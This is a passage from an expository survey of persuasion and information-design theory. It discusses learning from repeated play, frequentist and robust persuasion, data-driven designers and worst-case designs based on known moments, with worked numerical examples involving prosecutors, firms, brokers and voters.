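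Giordano's players do not reason about the designer's motives, and his results could change considerably if they did. If the two firms knew that the analyst wanted to maximise their combined payoff, they could work out that the analyst always tells both to stay small, and each would want to expand. More generally, players who could infer the true process from the designer's goal would hold correct beliefs, so the designer could implement only correlated equilibria. The judge who knows only that a test is positive for every guilty defendant could reason in a similar way. With a prior of 1/3, a prosecutor whose test had a false-positive rate of 50% or less could disclose the rate and still get a conviction. If the prosecutor does not disclose it, the judge has reason to think the rate is higher and should acquit.

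Doubt about the designer's goal can restore the firms' original belief. Suppose the firms think the analyst is equally likely to favour firm 1, firm 2 or both, and that the analyst always sends the pair of recommendations that matches this goal. In a single round, each of the three pairs then has probability 1/3, and obeying is optimal even for firms that think carefully about motives. Over several rounds, however, the firms would learn which kind of analyst they face.

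### Learning from repeated play

A firm that holds the selected belief in Chicken expects to hear "small" two thirds of the time. If the analyst always sends "small", then after ten rounds the firm has seen something it thought had a probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. The judge who expects the incriminating message in two thirds of cases but receives it in all of them should be equally surprised. More ambitious designs are easier to detect. With a prior probability of guilt of 10%, the prosecutor can still convict everyone by using nine messages, but the judge then expects the incriminating one only 20% of the time, so three in a row would have a probability of 0.8%.

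Players do not learn from surprising rounds if they apply Giordano's belief rule to the whole sequence of rounds. Suppose the firms know only that they never both hear "expand" in the same round. Under every loss in Giordano's class, they then treat all sequences that fit this statement as equally likely, so the rounds are independent and each of the three remaining cells has probability 1/3 in every round. After ten rounds of "small", the firms expect the same from the eleventh round as they did from the first.

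A firm can learn only if it gives weight to several possible processes. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over all distributions on the three cells, so it again initially assigns each cell probability 1/3. If it repeatedly hears "small", it comes to expect "small" more often, but it learns nothing about whether its rival heard "small" or "expand" in those cases. It still considers the two equally likely, so it still obeys.

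The firm's profits are more informative, because when it stays small it earns 5 if its rival also stays small and 2 if its rival expands. After n rounds in which both stayed small, a firm that hears "small" assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to its rival hearing "small" too. After one round this probability is 2/3, so expanding yields 7 · 2/3, or about 4.67, while staying small yields 4. The firm therefore prefers to expand in the second round even when it hears "small", and the analyst can no longer control its choice. With Aumann's payoffs, the players change their minds after two rounds.

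When the designer publishes the marginals, each player hears each message as often as the selected belief predicts. The division that expects to hear A two thirds of the time does. But the divisions also expect to choose the same standard in 4/9 of cases, and they never do. Under their belief, ten mismatches in a row would have a probability of (5/9)¹⁰, or about 0.3%. In Chicken, the firms believe that all three cells are equally likely. If they never both hear "expand", this is the only distribution in which each firm hears "small" as often as it expects, so any other would change how often at least one firm hears it.

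If players eventually learn how others act after each message, and respond optimally, the usual averaging argument implies that the long-run outcome is a correlated equilibrium. The designer's extra influence therefore lasts only while players are new or cannot see the results of their actions. For example, a judge may never discover which convicted defendants were innocent. Giordano leaves learning from past play as an open question.

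### Estimating a signal from past cases

In *Frequentist Persuasion*, Sood and Best (2025) study a decision maker who knows the signal only from data. The designer privately commits to a signal, and the decision maker sees K past cases, each a pair of a state and a message drawn independently from the true process. The decision maker estimates how likely each state is after a message, usually from its frequency in past cases with that message, and acts on the estimate. If a message has never come up, the decision maker takes the action that is best under the prior. The uncertainty comes from sampling, since a large enough sample would reveal the whole process.

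Consider again the judge with a prior of 1/3. The prosecutor reports every guilty defendant as "guilty", and does the same for a share z of innocent ones. The conviction rate is

(1/3 + 2z/3) · c(z),

where c(z) is the probability that at least half of the past defendants reported as "guilty" really were guilty. A higher z produces more incriminating reports but makes the judge less likely to believe them.

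With a large sample, the standard choice of z = 1/2, which leaves the judge indifferent, would be a mistake. The judge's estimate would fall just below 1/2 in about half of all samples, and the judge would then acquit everyone. The prosecutor does better with a slightly lower z. Sood and Best prove that as the sample size K grows, the prosecutor's best signal and payoff approach those of Bayesian persuasion, and z eventually approaches 1/2 from below. Some finite sample size therefore minimises the share of innocent defendants whom the prosecutor misreports.

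The following table illustrates this. The figures for 30 and 300 cases use a normal approximation.

| Past cases the judge sees | Innocent defendants reported as "guilty" | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 56% |
| 30 | 28% | 47% | 79% |
| 300 | 38% | 57% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 67% | 67% |

With one past case, the judge believes the report only if that defendant was guilty, which has probability 1/3 whatever the prosecutor does, so the prosecutor might as well report everyone as guilty. With unlimited data, the judge does no better than by acquitting everyone. A moderate sample is best for the judge because the prosecutor then has to leave a margin for error. If the prosecutor's signal were fixed, more data would help the judge.

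Sood and Best also argue that small samples can lead a designer to reveal less, even when both sides want the same thing. Their numerical example does not support this. With four equally likely states and four past cases, they value full disclosure at −0.09 and a signal that reveals nothing at 0.11. But under full disclosure, the message has come up before 68% of the time, and it then always leads to the right action, which is worth 1. In the remaining cases, the default action is worth 0.24 on average, so full disclosure is worth about 0.76.

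The effect can still occur. Suppose a car has one of 100 equally likely faults, and its owner knows ten past cases. Each fault has an exact repair worth 1, and there are two general repairs, each worth 0.9 for half of the faults and nothing for the others. If a helpful mechanic uses a separate code for each fault, the owner will have seen the code before less than 10% of the time. When the code is new, the owner must guess between the general repairs, so the average value across all cases is about 0.50. If the mechanic uses only two codes, one for each general repair, the owner will almost always have seen the code before, and the average value rises to about 0.89.

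Giordano's players know the published moments exactly. If they had to estimate the moments, designs that leave players indifferent would fail in the same way as z = 1/2. For example, division 2 is willing to obey both recommendations only if it thinks division 1 hears A exactly two thirds of the time. With a slightly higher estimate it would always choose A, and with a slightly lower one it would always choose B. In the divisions' game, a designer can avoid this problem by using several copies of each message to create a belief under which players strictly prefer to obey.

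### When other information may leak

In Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan's (2022) model of robust persuasion, the designer knows the prior but is uncertain what else the decision maker might learn. The decision maker understands the designer's signal and updates correctly. The designer first finds the signals with the best worst-case payoff, assuming that an adversary supplies the additional information and breaks ties. The designer then picks the one among them that would do best if the designer's own guess about the environment were right.

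For the prosecutor with a prior of 1/3, this means telling the judge everything. Suppose the prosecutor's signal raises the probability of guilt to x > 1/2. An adverse witness could split these cases into those where guilt is certain and those where its probability is exactly 1/2. If the judge acquits when indifferent, only a share 2x − 1 of the cases end in conviction. For example, a signal that raises the probability of guilt to 60% in 5/9 of cases would produce a conviction rate of 56% without the witness, but it guarantees only 5/9 · 0.2, or 11%. Full disclosure guarantees 33%, because the witness has nothing to add, and no other signal guarantees as much.

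Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, ask what a designer's choices would have to look like for this model to describe them. Their designer chooses both a signal σ and a menu A of options for the decision maker. Each signal has a set L(σ) of more informative signals that might take its place, and the designer ranks pairs by

V(A, σ) = inf E[designer's payoff from A under π], over all π in L(σ),

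with ties again going against the designer. They show which conditions on the designer's preferences are equivalent to this formula. The new one requires that the designer's fear of leaks does not depend on the menu.

Kitano and Yanagita note that Dworczak and Pavan's argument for full disclosure still applies if every signal might leak completely, because no signal can then guarantee more than full disclosure does. But their model also assumes that nothing leaks if the designer sends no signal, as when leaks come from people checking what they were told. A designer who is happy with what the decision maker would do without a signal can therefore stay silent.

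Leaks would also threaten Giordano's designer. If someone else revealed that firm 1 always hears "small", firm 2 would expect firm 1 to stay small and would expand. If any further moment might leak, the designer can safely choose only an outcome that would still hold under full disclosure, which means a correlated equilibrium.

A designer might instead know each of the decision maker's payoffs only to within a small interval. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove that such a designer, when planning for the worst case or minimising regret, gets almost the standard payoff if and only if the standard payoff does not depend on how the decision maker breaks ties. Almost all persuasion problems meet this condition. A prosecutor, for instance, can avoid relying on a tie by aiming for a 51% probability of guilt instead of 50%.

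It fails in one of their examples, in which a recruiter can reject a job candidate or offer a short or a long contract. The candidate values these outcomes at 0, 0.1 and 1, and is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified. If the recruiter is indifferent between the two contracts when certain that the candidate is qualified, and prefers the short one otherwise, the candidate can get an average of 0.5 by revealing everything. But if the long contract is even slightly worse for the recruiter, the recruiter never offers it, and the candidate gets less than 0.1.

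### A designer who has seen only past decisions

In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a designer who does not know the prior and tries to infer it from past decisions. The decision maker does know the prior. For example, a new prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants and that it convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 1/2, but does not know what evidence the court has seen.

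Suppose 40% of past defendants were convicted. If earlier prosecutors got as many convictions as they could, half of the convicted defendants were guilty and all the acquitted ones were innocent, so 20% of defendants are guilty. If they instead tried to avoid convictions, all the convicted defendants and half of the acquitted ones were guilty, so 70% of defendants are guilty. Any share in between is also possible.

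The prosecutor maximises the worst-case conviction rate over this range by acting as if the prior were 20%. She recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones, which guarantees a conviction rate of 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.25 = 40%. If more defendants are guilty, the recommendation becomes more frequent and more convincing. At a prior of 70%, the conviction rate is 77.5%.

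Rosenthal proves that this approach works with two states if one of them always favours actions the designer prefers. With more than two actions, the designer can sometimes guarantee more than earlier designers achieved. For example, if three actions worth 0, 1 and 2 to the designer were equally common in the past, earlier designers averaged 1, but the designer can guarantee 7/6.

With two actions and three or more states, however, no signal guarantees the designer even the past rate, unless that rate was 0% or 100%. Suppose an investor who buys shares in a company gains −2 if the company is bad, −1 if it is mediocre and 1 if it is good. A broker who wants to sell knows only that investors bought half of the time. If 50% of companies are bad, 25% mediocre and 25% good, the broker should recommend all mediocre and good companies, which leaves investors just willing to buy. But the data are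 also consistent with no bad companies, 75% mediocre and 25% good. The same rule would then recommend every company, and investors would never buy because they would lose 0.5 on average.

The broker can solve this problem by learning some moments of the prior, and Rosenthal characterises which ones are enough. The remaining uncertainty must not allow a change that makes a recommendation more frequent but less convincing, or the reverse. For example, it is enough to learn the probability of each state in which the decision maker would rather not take the designer's preferred action. For the broker, these probabilities are the shares of bad and mediocre companies.

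### Designers who know only moments

In another group of models, the designer knows only some moments of a distribution and plans for the worst case among all distributions with those moments. Rosenthal points out that the moments in these models are given, whereas in identification design the designer creates the uncertainty by choosing what to disclose.

Carrasco and colleagues (2018) study a seller who does not know how much buyers value a product. According to *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (Sapiro-Gheiler, 2023), the seller knows the first N − 1 moments of the buyers' values and an upper bound on the Nth. The best payment rule follows a polynomial of degree N, adjusted so that payments are never negative and never fall as the buyer's value rises.

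Suppose a seller knows only that buyers' values for a product lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2. If the seller sets a fixed price p, the worst case is that some buyers value the product at 1 and the rest value it at just under p. The share who buy is then (1/2 − p)/(1 − p). The best fixed price is about 0.29, which guarantees revenue of only 0.086 per potential buyer.

A random price does better. If the seller draws the price from the interval between r and 1 with density 1/(p · ln(1/r)), a buyer with value v above r pays, on average,

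(v − r)/ln(1/r),

and a buyer with a lower value pays nothing. The payment is never below this straight line, so average revenue is at least (1/2 − r)/ln(1/r), whatever the distribution of values. The best choice is r ≈ 0.187, which guarantees revenue of about 0.187, more than twice as much as a fixed price. The guarantee depends only on the average value because the payment line is straight. With more known moments, the seller can replace the line with a polynomial.

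Sapiro-Gheiler applies the same worst-case approach to persuasion. A politician wants voters to support a programme that is either good or bad. Each voter supports it if the probability that it is good exceeds a personal threshold, and the politician knows only the average threshold. The voters know their own thresholds, the prior and the signal.

Suppose the programme is equally likely to be good or bad, and the average threshold is 0.4. If the politician says nothing, only 20% support is guaranteed, because 80% of voters might have a threshold of exactly 0.5 and the rest a threshold of 0. Revealing the truth guarantees an average of 30%. The best signal makes every posterior between 0 and 1 equally likely. A voter with threshold r then supports the programme with probability 1 − r, so average support is 1 − 0.4 = 60% for any distribution of thresholds with this average.

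If the programme is less likely to be good, the politician cannot spread posteriors evenly over the whole range. With a prior of 1/3 and the same average threshold, the best signal has a one-in-six chance of revealing that the programme is bad, and otherwise spreads posteriors evenly between 0 and 0.8. This guarantees average support of about 42%.
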